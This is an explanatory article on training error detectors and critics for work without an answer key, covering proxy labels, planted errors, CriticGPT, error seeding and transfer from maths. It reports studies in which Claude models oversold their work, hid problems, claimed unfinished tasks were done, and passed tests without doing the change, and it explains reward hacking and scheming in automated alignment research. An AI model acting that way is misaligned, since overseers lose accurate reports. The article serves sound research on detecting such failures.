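# Training error detectors for domains with no answer key

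## What an error detector is, and what it lacks without an answer key

An error detector is a model that takes a piece of work as input and outputs a judgement on whether it is wrong, where, or why. The work might be a proof, an essay, a forecast, a research plan or the record of what an AI agent did on a computer. The detector usually receives the task as well, because the same code can be right for one task and wrong for another.

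An error detector's output takes one of three forms. A score is a single number, usually the probability that the work contains an error. A location marks the sentence, step or line where the work goes wrong. A written fault explains the problem in words, and a detector that writes out faults is called a critic. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also requires a critique to include a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that someone can check from a short excerpt without judging the whole answer. A valid witness proves the answer wrong, but the lack of one doesn't prove it right, because the critics may have missed an error.

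A judge is a model or person that scores a piece of work, gives a verdict on it, or states a preference between two pieces. A reward model is a judge whose score developers use to train another model.

Developers ordinarily train a detector on labeled examples. Each example is a piece of work x with a label Y, which is 1 if the work is wrong and 0 if it is right. The model takes x as input and outputs p, its estimate of the probability that the work is wrong. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, usually −log p when the work is wrong and −log(1 − p) when it is right. Over many examples, the output with the lowest average penalty is P(Y = 1 | x), the probability that work with these features is wrong. Developers can train a detector to locate errors in the same way by labeling every step. They can train a critic, which describes faults in writing, by rewarding descriptions that match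 known errors. All of these methods require an answer key, a record of which outputs are correct that is reliable enough for training and testing.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector reads 100 passages, of which 20 are wrong, and assigns each passage one of three probabilities of error.

| Detector's stated probability of error | Passages | Actually wrong | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
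| 0.90 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 3 | 57 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector flags ten passages, and eight of them are wrong. Recall, the share of real errors that it flags, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Precision, the share of flags that are real errors, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 raises recall to 85% (17 of 20) and cuts precision to about 43% (17 of 40). Neither number means much without the other; a detector that flags everything, for example, has perfect recall.

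AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong passage as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. There are 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs here, and the detector puts the equivalent of 1,325 in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

A detector is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. This one is well calibrated in the lower two rows, where 30% and 5% of the passages are wrong, and overconfident in the top row, where its stated probability is 90% but 80% of the passages are wrong. Calibration can change without affecting AUROC. If the three scores were replaced with 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the AUROC would stay the same because the order is the same, but the probabilities would be far from the observed frequencies.

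Calculating any of these numbers requires the "actually wrong" column. Without an answer key, a developer has no training signal and no way to measure how well the training went.

### Three ways to lack an answer key

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. People can still do some fuzzy tasks well, such as labelling whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exact rules for it. The difficulty starts with tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise, where human judgement about the output is systematically flawed. Such tasks can lack an answer key for three different reasons.

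Sometimes the correct answer isn't known until later. A forecast that a law will pass by June has no label until June. A bet on a research direction takes years to judge, and the outcome is less definite.

The correct answer may be contested. Competent readers disagree about whether an essay's argument holds, and no later event will settle the matter. Most long-form writing has this problem, although individual facts in an essay may be easy to check.

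The answer may also be unobservable, meaning that the work is right or wrong but nothing the developer routinely records shows which. Long agent tasks are the main case. Ryan Greenblatt describes one in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 report from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, a style that lets a program pause one job to run another. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. A detector trained on test results would have learned to approve that run.

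Research judgement falls into more than one category. Whether a research direction pays off is known only after a delay, and whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusion is often contested. In research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, part of the answer is unobservable. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a member of the Institute's alignment team, attributes this to a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to obtain. A trading agent can practise with virtual money and then with real money, and its developer can learn something even from a bad loss. The direct test of whether a superintelligent system is aligned would be to deploy it and see whether catastrophe follows. Waiting eventually supplies the labels for a forecast, but it does not help with this problem.

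### What a detector learns from a proxy label

Developers who lack Y train on something they can observe, such as a reviewer's flag, a citation count or a passing test. Call this proxy label Z. The training procedure is the same as before, so the detector learns P(Z = 1 | x), the probability that a reviewer would flag the work. How far this departs from the probability that the work is wrong depends on two error rates. Let m(x) be the chance that the reviewer misses a real error in work x, and f(x) the chance of a false alarm on x when it is correct. Then

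P(Z = 1 | x) = (1 − m(x)) · P(Y = 1 | x) + f(x) · (1 − P(Y = 1 | x)).

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives this relation in general form, assuming that m(x) + f(x) is less than 1. If the sum equals 1, the label carries no information about that piece of work.

In the benign case, reviewers' error rates are the same whatever the work is like. If they miss 30% of errors and raise false alarms on 10% of correct work, the formula reduces to 0.1 + 0.6 · P(Y = 1 | x). A passage with a 50% chance of being wrong then gets a score of 0.40, so the scores are miscalibrated. But work that is more likely to be wrong still always gets a higher score. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) contains the same result for ranking: this kind of noise changes the best cut-off but not the best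 ordering. The noise does compress the scores, so the detector needs more examples to learn the ordering.

The guarantee can fail when reviewers' error rates depend on the work they are reviewing. Suppose reviewers flag only 20% of passages that are fluent but wrong, and 30% of passages that are clumsy but correct. A detector trained on their flags, even with unlimited data, will give the wrong passages a score of 0.20 and the correct ones 0.30, so it will rank the correct passages as more suspect.

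| Passage | Truth | Share that reviewers flag, and so the detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | Wrong | 0.70 |
| Clumsy | Correct | 0.30 |
| Fluent | Wrong | 0.20 |
| Fluent | Correct | 0.05 |

This detector is perfectly calibrated against the reviewers' flags, with an AUROC of 0.80. Its AUROC against the truth is still 0.75, but with a cut-off of 0.25 it flags every clumsy passage, right or wrong, and misses every fluent error. More labels of the same kind would only make these scores more precise. A majority vote of five independent reviewers doesn't correct the ranking either, since it flags about 6% of the fluent wrong passages and 16% of the clumsy correct ones.

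Noise that depends on the work does not always do this. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking stays the same for a broad class of such noise in which, roughly, labellers err most on the most uncertain cases. They also show that if misses and false alarms are equally likely on any given item, and each has a probability below one half, an ideal detector still puts every item on the correct side of 50%, though the order within each side may change. So the damaging pattern is one in which something other than difficulty, such as polish, causes the reviewers' mistakes.

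Human labels probably have this pattern. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies which found that people favour longer answers and answers that match their own beliefs, and that reward models use length as a stand-in for quality. One of those studies found that models trained on human feedback learned to defend incorrect answers with more convincing fabricated or cherry-picked evidence, which raised human approval while barely changing correctness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models, which are judges trained on people's choices between two answers. When features such as length and formatting were varied one at a time, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. A detector can therefore exaggerate the bias in its labels as well as inherit it. Simulations that flip labels at random don't capture these biases, and *Robustness to Label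 Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) argues that any test of noise which ignores the features of the item is too optimistic.

### Undetected errors in automated research

Under a plan that Bowkis and colleagues call a leading proposal for aligning superintelligent systems, AI agents would do a growing share of alignment research, and each generation would help establish that the next is safe. This work would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues claim that this assessment could be confidently wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

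Researchers cannot measure the alignment of an advanced system directly. They measure proxies, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much the results mean. That judgement is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, so agents trained on human feedback about it will learn the flaws in that feedback. Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss, so the remaining errors are in work where m(x) is high. Agents will also make some mistakes that a human researcher is unlikely to make or look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

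Errors can enter at the last step even when every paper is sound. If ten papers each suggest that a model is safe but all rest on the same unproven assumption about how models work, their conclusions may all be wrong, so together they are weaker evidence than they seem. Later experiments tend to expose such mistakes in physics, but in alignment a mistake might surface only after deployment.

This is an argument, and the paper contains no measurement of how often such errors occur. Some evidence about the easier end of the range comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known problems in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced all ten, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. On the seven problems for which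 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, though the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. These results are encouraging for research that has something close to an answer key, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose the problems partly because public benchmarks can score them, and they contrast this with the hard-to-supervise work that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

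People disagree about how much alignment research is of that sort. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, regards a lot of alignment research as normal empirical science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. Reviewers who know that AI-written research is unreliable might also trust all of it less. That would protect them from overconfidence but waste much of the good work, because they still wouldn't know which papers are wrong. The detector is meant to identify those papers.

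In a Redwood Research report, Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished, mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check with a program. Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but the reviewer missed cheating more often when it hadn't been told what kind to look for, and a persuasive write-up sometimes convinced it. In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to show some data from a dataset whose questions gave away part of their own answers. The model presented the sample as if nothing were wrong but named the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues, so detecting an error and reporting it unprompted are evidently separate skills. Greenblatt estimates that prompting and review measures tailored to each problem resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50%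 of another. Greenblatt acknowledges that these are one person's impressions from unusually demanding use, and newer models have since overtaken the ones used.

A reader's summary in the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives the classic explanation. Training can favour real success over apparent success only where the grader can tell them apart. Where it cannot, both earn the same reward, and apparent success is cheaper to produce. (Raising the grader's score without improving the work is known as reward hacking.)

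The main pushback in that discussion came from an AI company employee who accepted most of the observations but objected to the mood. The employee wrote that current models do not scheme or seek power across contexts, and generally admit mistakes when asked directly. The employee attributed their failings to learned habits, which are easier to detect and measure than strategic deception would be. Greenblatt largely agreed but found this less reassuring. Another reader reported that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the report, was better at finishing whole tasks. A further commenter raised what seems to me the harder problem for anyone building a detector, which is that models might stop overselling altogether and still make innocent mistakes that look right both to people and to the models themselves.

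Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like those in the report, but thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and no program can check the result.

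## Planting errors to create a known answer

A developer who has no answer key can make a partial one by planting errors. The developer copies a piece of work believed to be sound, inserts a mistake in the copy, and records where the mistake is and why it is wrong. The developer then labels the altered copy "wrong" and the original "right". A critic can train on both, because the developer can check any fault it describes against the record. In testing, the share of planted errors that the critic finds is its recall, and its flags on the originals show how often it flags errors that aren't there.

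These labels are imperfect. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out that some papers already contain real mistakes, and that an inserted change may be an acceptable variation. An unrecorded mistake in the original has the same effect on training as a reviewer's miss, and a harmless insertion the same effect as a false alarm. Researchers checked 40 insertions by hand for *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) and judged 33 to be valid errors, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous.

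### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used this method to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python answers written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

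Human contractors still graded the critiques. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed more when they knew of a planted bug to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, and McAleese and colleagues suspect the noisier rankings were the cause.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. By a rough extrapolation, getting the same improvement from a larger model alone would have taken about 30 times as much pre-training compute. On natural bugs that contractors had caught earlier, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

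There was also some sign of transfer beyond code. OpenAI ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. Where the critic raised a problem, a second look with the critique in hand led contractors to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases, against 6% for a second rating without critiques. (The critic had picked which answers got the second look, so this is not a like-for-like comparison.)

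The results were worse on hard competition problems, where a test suite supplied a real answer key. Contractors saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, each with a critique, and the critiques did not significantly help them pick the right one.

### Finding more errors and inventing more

A critic that makes more claims will find more bugs and also report more bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. For each piece of code they generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

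r + λ · n,

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages that the critique highlights, and λ sets how much length counts. A higher λ selects longer critiques, with higher recall and more invented problems. They did not know which setting would be best for training other models, since finding out would have meant repeating the whole data collection at each setting. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's output caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

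A test set that contains only flawed work cannot reveal this problem, because a model that flags nearly everything would score well on it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the full text of published articles from eight journals and asked whether each article contained clear errors in its research methods, with instructions to leave out anything they were unsure about. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B reported clear errors in over 90% of the articles from each of five journals, and Google's Gemma 3 27B did so in at least 97% of the articles from every journal. In an informal check of 30 articles, Thelwall found that some of the reported errors were wrong, others were right but trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and two were plausible but too complex to be sure about.

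Newer systems seem to raise fewer false alarms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran twelve reviewing systems on clean and altered copies of 30 preprints, and report false-positive rates below 10% for most of the systems. These rates aren't directly comparable with Thelwall's figure, which counts every article with at least one claimed error. Zubeldia and colleagues checked individual flags with other models and with code, and did not count flags that turned out to be right as false.

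Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false flags in real work, because errors are usually rarer there than in planted data. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong passages and flags 10% of correct ones. If half of 1,000 test passages contain a planted error, it raises 400 true flags and 50 false ones, for a precision of 89%. If only 5% of 1,000 real passages are wrong, it raises 40 true flags and 95 false ones, and precision falls to 30%. The error probabilities it gives for the real passages will also be too high unless the developer corrects for the lower base rate.

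### Models that plant the errors

Contractors are slow and expensive, so most later projects have used language models to insert the mistakes. *FormalRx* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to build a training set for detecting bad translations of mathematical statements into formal code. The model turned 17,000 correct pairs into about 70,000 faulty ones, each with an error category, a location and an explanation. The final set kept the 52,521 that compiled and passed a second model's check.

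For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tried to plant errors that matter to a paper's conclusions. They took 623 machine learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference and had a model list each paper's main claims, then alter the text to undermine one claim at a time. A fresh copy of the same model was told that the altered paper contained an error and searched for it, and Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found. About 5% of the 9,154 errors GPT-5 wrote passed all the filters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors passed more often. The final benchmark has 713 altered papers with one error each, 448 from Gemini and 265 from GPT-5, so some original papers appear twice. Annotators judged 57 of 59 sampled GPT-5 errors and 53 of 59 sampled Gemini errors to be valid.

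GPT-5 did best of the five models tested, finding 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten passages and 9.0% when only its top choice counted. Recall is low partly because the benchmark filters out any error that the model that inserted it can find. GPT-5 found 44.0% of the errors Gemini inserted and 30.9% of those it inserted itself.

Later models have found a larger share of planted errors, though the errors were different. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61.3% of them in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. Their own system, Skepthical, which has separate modules for mathematics, numbers and citations, found 70.6% and 76.7%. It was the only system that always retrieved the cited papers, and in astrophysics it caught 46.7% of the planted citation errors,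 while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Two small open models built for reviewing found fewer than 3% of the errors in either field. One had trained on about 79,000 human reviews, which evidently did not teach it to find these errors, though its small size may explain the failure.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models caught nearly all of an easy first batch, so Litvak also began deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in catching its 71 errors. Nobody knows how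 many of its other comments were correct, because the original papers have faults of their own.

Recognizing that a solution is flawed is different from identifying the flaw, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested models on each separately in *FindTheFlaws*. They assembled five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, in which experts had marked or described the flaws. Some flaws were deliberate, and others were natural mistakes by models. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones but worse at identifying the flaw that the expert had named.

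The hardest cases were arguments that gave the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in 40.1% of these arguments and human experts in 26.4%, which suggests that the answer key may be unreliable here. A detector trained only on "right" and "wrong" labels gets full credit for a correct verdict even if its explanation is bad. Trainers can withhold that credit if they have a record of the planted fault.

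### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Planted errors can also help to estimate how many real errors remain in a piece of work. Suppose an editor plants 20 errors in a long report and gives it to a reviewer, who finds 12 of them along with 18 real ones. The reviewer's recall on planted errors is 12/20, or 60%. If recall on real errors is the same, the 18 found are 60% of the total, so the report contained about

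18 × 20 / 12 = 30

real errors, and 12 are still there. This is known as error seeding.

The estimate assumes that a real error is as likely to be found as a planted one. If the planted errors are easier to find, the estimate is too low. If recall on real errors were only 40%, for example, the 18 found would imply 45 in total and 27 missed. The estimate is too high if the planted errors are harder to find, as they may be after a filter like the one in FLAWS, or if some of the 18 "real" errors are false alarms. If six are false alarms, 12 remain, and the original calculation gives a total of 20.

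Litvak suggests doing this separately for each type of error. If reviewers catch only 10% of the planted errors of one type, the editor multiplies the number of real errors found of that type by ten. But if reviewers catch no errors of a type, the recall and the number found are both zero, and the calculation gives no answer. Litvak concludes that the method probably won't work yet, because there are types of error that nobody catches.

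Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, needs no planted errors. Two reviewers read the same report independently. One finds 20 real errors and the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests a recall of 50%. If 15 errors are half of the total, the total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about five remain.

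The assumption here is that an error found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. That fails when hard faults are hard for everyone. Suppose the report contains another 20 errors that neither reviewer is able to see. The counts of 20, 15 and 10 don't change, and neither does the estimate of 30, but the true total is 50 and the number missed is 25 rather than five. Less extreme differences in difficulty push the estimate down in the same way, because the two lists overlap on the easy errors. (Reviewers who specialise in different kinds of error overlap too little, and the estimate is then too high.)

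With AI reviewers, capture-recapture seems more likely to underestimate the number of errors than to overestimate it. The seven omissions in Litvak's experiment would have appeared on no reviewer's list, so comparing the lists could not have revealed them. Litvak knew about them only because he had planted them. A low estimate is therefore poor evidence that a paper is free of errors, though a high one is a good reason to keep looking.

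### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

CriticGPT did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Planted bugs were still useful training data. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, on natural bugs too.

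*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) more directly compares training on real responses with training on synthetic errors, using critics that detect when a model has misread a value in a table. The critic trained on real model responses improved on the untrained model everywhere, raising overall F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 69.5% to 78.2%. The critic trained on synthetic errors gained more on the model or the dataset it had trained on, but became worse than the untrained model on financial tables and on responses from a different sort of model. A developer without an answer key lacks labels on real responses, so the better option may not be available.

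Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested their reviewing system on planted contradictions. They had a model turn each of 257 conference papers into a graph that links its main claims to the supporting claims, evidence and methods. They then planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from a main claim. With four reviews per paper, the system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims and a smaller share of those further away.

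On real papers that their authors had withdrawn, the same system raised the problem stated in the withdrawal notice in 16% of cases, or 26% counting similar concerns. Part of the drop is probably because the withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, while the system was built for machine learning, and because withdrawal notices are often vague. But the planted text may also have been easier to spot. In a sample of 50 contradictions, human raters found that 34% did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

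Stronger systems can find many natural errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) uses part of SPOT, a benchmark of papers with verified mistakes that led to corrections or retractions. This part contains 29 equation or proof errors in 26 mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors. The Paper Assistant Tool, which splits a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. The best result in the original SPOT paper was 21.1%, but that paper used a stricter grader and older models.

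That is 26 errors out of 29, a small sample. The tool can also search the web, where it could find public retraction notices. Teo and colleagues switched off web search on withdrawn papers for this reason. Recall also doesn't measure how many other complaints the tool raises. Jayaram and colleagues warn that ten independent passes with ten complaints each could leave a person with about 100 complaints to check for one critical error. When they offered the tool to authors at two conferences, over 90% of those who answered a survey found it mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

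Natural test sets are also biased, because they contain only errors that somebody noticed. McAleese and colleagues found that natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to catch than planted ones, which is to be expected, since people had already caught all the natural bugs once. A detector could do well on both planted errors and retracted papers and still miss errors that nobody has thought to plant or managed to find.

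### When the insertion leaves a trace

A detector can also learn to recognise signs that an error was planted. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined benchmarks in which a judge must identify the step that caused an AI agent's run to fail. One benchmark plants errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at a single step and then letting the run continue. In runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, the steps after the insertion contain no written reasoning. A rule that always picks the last step with reasoning is therefore right in 310 of 311 runs, even though it ignores the content of the steps.

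On the original benchmark, judges trained on these labels scored between 99.7% and 100%, while GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 58.8%. Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning and left the planted error in place. The untrained judges lost at most nine percentage points, but the trained ones lost between 31 and 99, a weakness the original benchmark did not reveal.

The wording of the planted step also revealed the error. A simple word-count classifier, given each step alone, found every planted error in ALFAgent, relying most on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". In a second agent system, where the reasoning continued after the error, it still found 95% of the planted errors. Xu and Gao also studied a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures.

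| Method | Planted failures located | Natural failures located |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Classifier on a model's internal activity | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

Unlike the two language models, the classifiers had trained on similar data. Subject matter may explain some of the gap, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other agent tasks. On those other tasks alone, the classifiers' gaps shrank to roughly 10 points and could be due to chance. In a larger sample of 468 such failures, the words of a turn still helped to locate planted errors but not natural ones.

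OpenAI had looked for such traces by training separate models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did this poorly, which is somewhat reassuring, but larger ones did steadily better. A developer can also make harmless edits to the "right" copies, using the same model and procedure, so that signs of editing no longer predict the label. This would have fixed ALFAgent only if the harmless edits had also interrupted the reasoning.

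Such controls don't help with faults that nobody knows how to plant. A developer can flip a sign or reverse the conclusion of a cited paper and be fairly sure that the result is wrong. It is much harder to make a good research direction slightly worse in a way that experts would agree on. Zubeldia and colleagues left significance and novelty out of their benchmark because these qualities are harder to quantify. *Tampered ML* (2026) gets somewhat closer to testing judgement by showing a model two short, closely matched experiment designs, one with a planted methodological flaw, and asking which is sounder. However, the model doesn't have to decide whether to flag anything at all, whereas a reviewer of a single real paper does.

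## Training where answers exist and applying the detector where they do not

Realistic flaws are hard to plant in a research plan, but mathematics and code supply natural errors in any quantity. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of problems, check the answers or run the tests, and train a judge to predict which attempts failed. The developer then uses the judge on essays, plans or agent runs that nobody can check. The developer can also train the judge on easy questions and use it on hard ones.

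### What has to carry over

The judge learns to predict errors from whatever features accompany them in the training domain. Some of these features are real faults, such as a step that doesn't follow from the one before, and a judge that detects them might also catch a bad inference in an essay. Others are only superficial features that wrong answers in that domain tend to share.

Suppose that 80% of the wrong solutions in the mathematics data are long, compared with 20% of the right ones, because the model that wrote them writes more when it can't solve a problem. A judge that relies on length alone has an AUROC of 0.80 on this data and will score about the same on new problems of the same kind. If length is unrelated to error in essays, the judge's AUROC on essays is 0.50. If 60% of sound essays are long but only 30% of flawed ones are, its AUROC is 0.35, which is worse than guessing.

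Shortcuts like this are hard to remove. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built tests in which a model must judge whether a solution is correct, and tried to remove patterns that gave away the answer. AI agents working on the tests still found some. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In code, the agents could group solutions by the model that had written them and work out which groups were more often correct. Methods that used these patterns also did well on the separate test problems meant to expose overfitting, which in code were harder than the training problems.

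A judge that has learned to find real faults also needs knowledge of what counts as a fault in the new domain. Practice on proofs doesn't teach it when a control group is inadequate. Large language models already have a good deal of knowledge about control groups, so the hope is that training on mathematics makes them better at applying it.

### Meta's trained judge

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes RLLM, a method from Meta that trains one language model to judge answers and then uses its scores to train another. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 answers to each problem in a set. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer right or wrong, because many of the correct answers were expressions, such as matrices or inequalities, that can be written in several ways and that simple rules compare badly. The judge, Qwen3-32B,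 reasoned in writing about each answer before scoring it, and earned a reward of 1 if the score matched the label and 0 if not. It trained on 18,774 examples, balanced between right and wrong answers.

The judge's scores then served as the reward for training the 1.7B model on 3,000 mathematics problems without reference answers. The table gives the 1.7B model's accuracy after this training, both averaged over five mathematics competitions and on a set of physics problems whose answers are also hard to check by rule.

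| Judge that supplied the reward | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| AceMath-7B, which scores without reasoning | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the 1.7B model's answers | 43.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers | 41.1% | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's answers | 40.4% | not reported |

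Most of the improvement in mathematics came from using a large model that reasons before it scores. Training that model as a judge added another 1.5 points. The gain in physics looks like transfer, since the 1.7B model trained only on mathematics, but some of the judge's own training problems came from a collection that also covers physics. When reference answers were available, the trained judge also beat a rule-based checker as a source of reward, by 43.2% to 35.7% in mathematics.

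Aggarwal and colleagues also report gains on uncheckable tasks, using ordinary chat requests. On AlpacaEval, where another model compares answers and the score is a length-corrected win rate, the 1.7B model rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, compared with 43.0% using the best conventional reward model. On creative writing it rose from 6.9% to 14.7%, compared with a best conventional result of 15.8%. But the judge in these experiments was an untrained copy of the 1.7B model, comparing pairs of its own answers. (One figure caption names the trained 32B judge, but the detailed results and the text do not.) Aggarwal and colleagues leave training a judge for such tasks to future work, so the experiments don't show whether practice on mathematics improves a judge of open-ended writing.

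The last two rows of the table are closer to a test of transfer. These judges had the same starting model and training method, and both became more accurate on new answers from the model whose work they had trained on. But they were no more useful than the untrained judge, and perhaps slightly less, when judging the 1.7B model's answers. The differences are only a point or two, on small sets of competition problems. Still, if a judge's training stops helping when a different model writes the mathematics, there is little reason to assume it will help with essays.

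Training also did not help when the judge was no stronger than the model it judged. A 1.7B judge trained on its own answers was barely more accurate than before, and the model it rewarded reached 37.8%, compared with 38.8% when the judge was untrained.

### Separating the training prompts from the reward

Developers often train models on mathematics with a "verifier", a program that compares the final answer with a reference. For conversation, they often use a reward model, which has learned people's preferences and scores the whole response without a reference. If the results differ, it is unclear whether the prompts or the reward caused the difference. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts, using the same training procedure each time. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions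 from many academic subjects ("web" below), or open-ended chat.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
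| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The gains in mathematics and code hardly depended on the choice of prompts or on whether the reward came from a verifier or a reward model. Training on chat prompts with no reference answers worked about as well on MATH500 as training on mathematics with a verifier, though the verifier-trained model did slightly better on the hardest competition problems. Chat scores depended on both choices. With a verifier, they stayed low whatever the prompts, and a similar model trained on 46 times as many verifiable questions did no better. With the reward model, they rose as the prompts became more open-ended.

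These results measure the trained models, and we can infer little from them about how well the judges detect errors. The verifier needs a reference answer to compare against, so it never judged a chat response. The study therefore shows that practice at solving mathematics doesn't bring out everything that chat benchmarks reward, but not whether a judge trained on mathematics can find faults in an essay.

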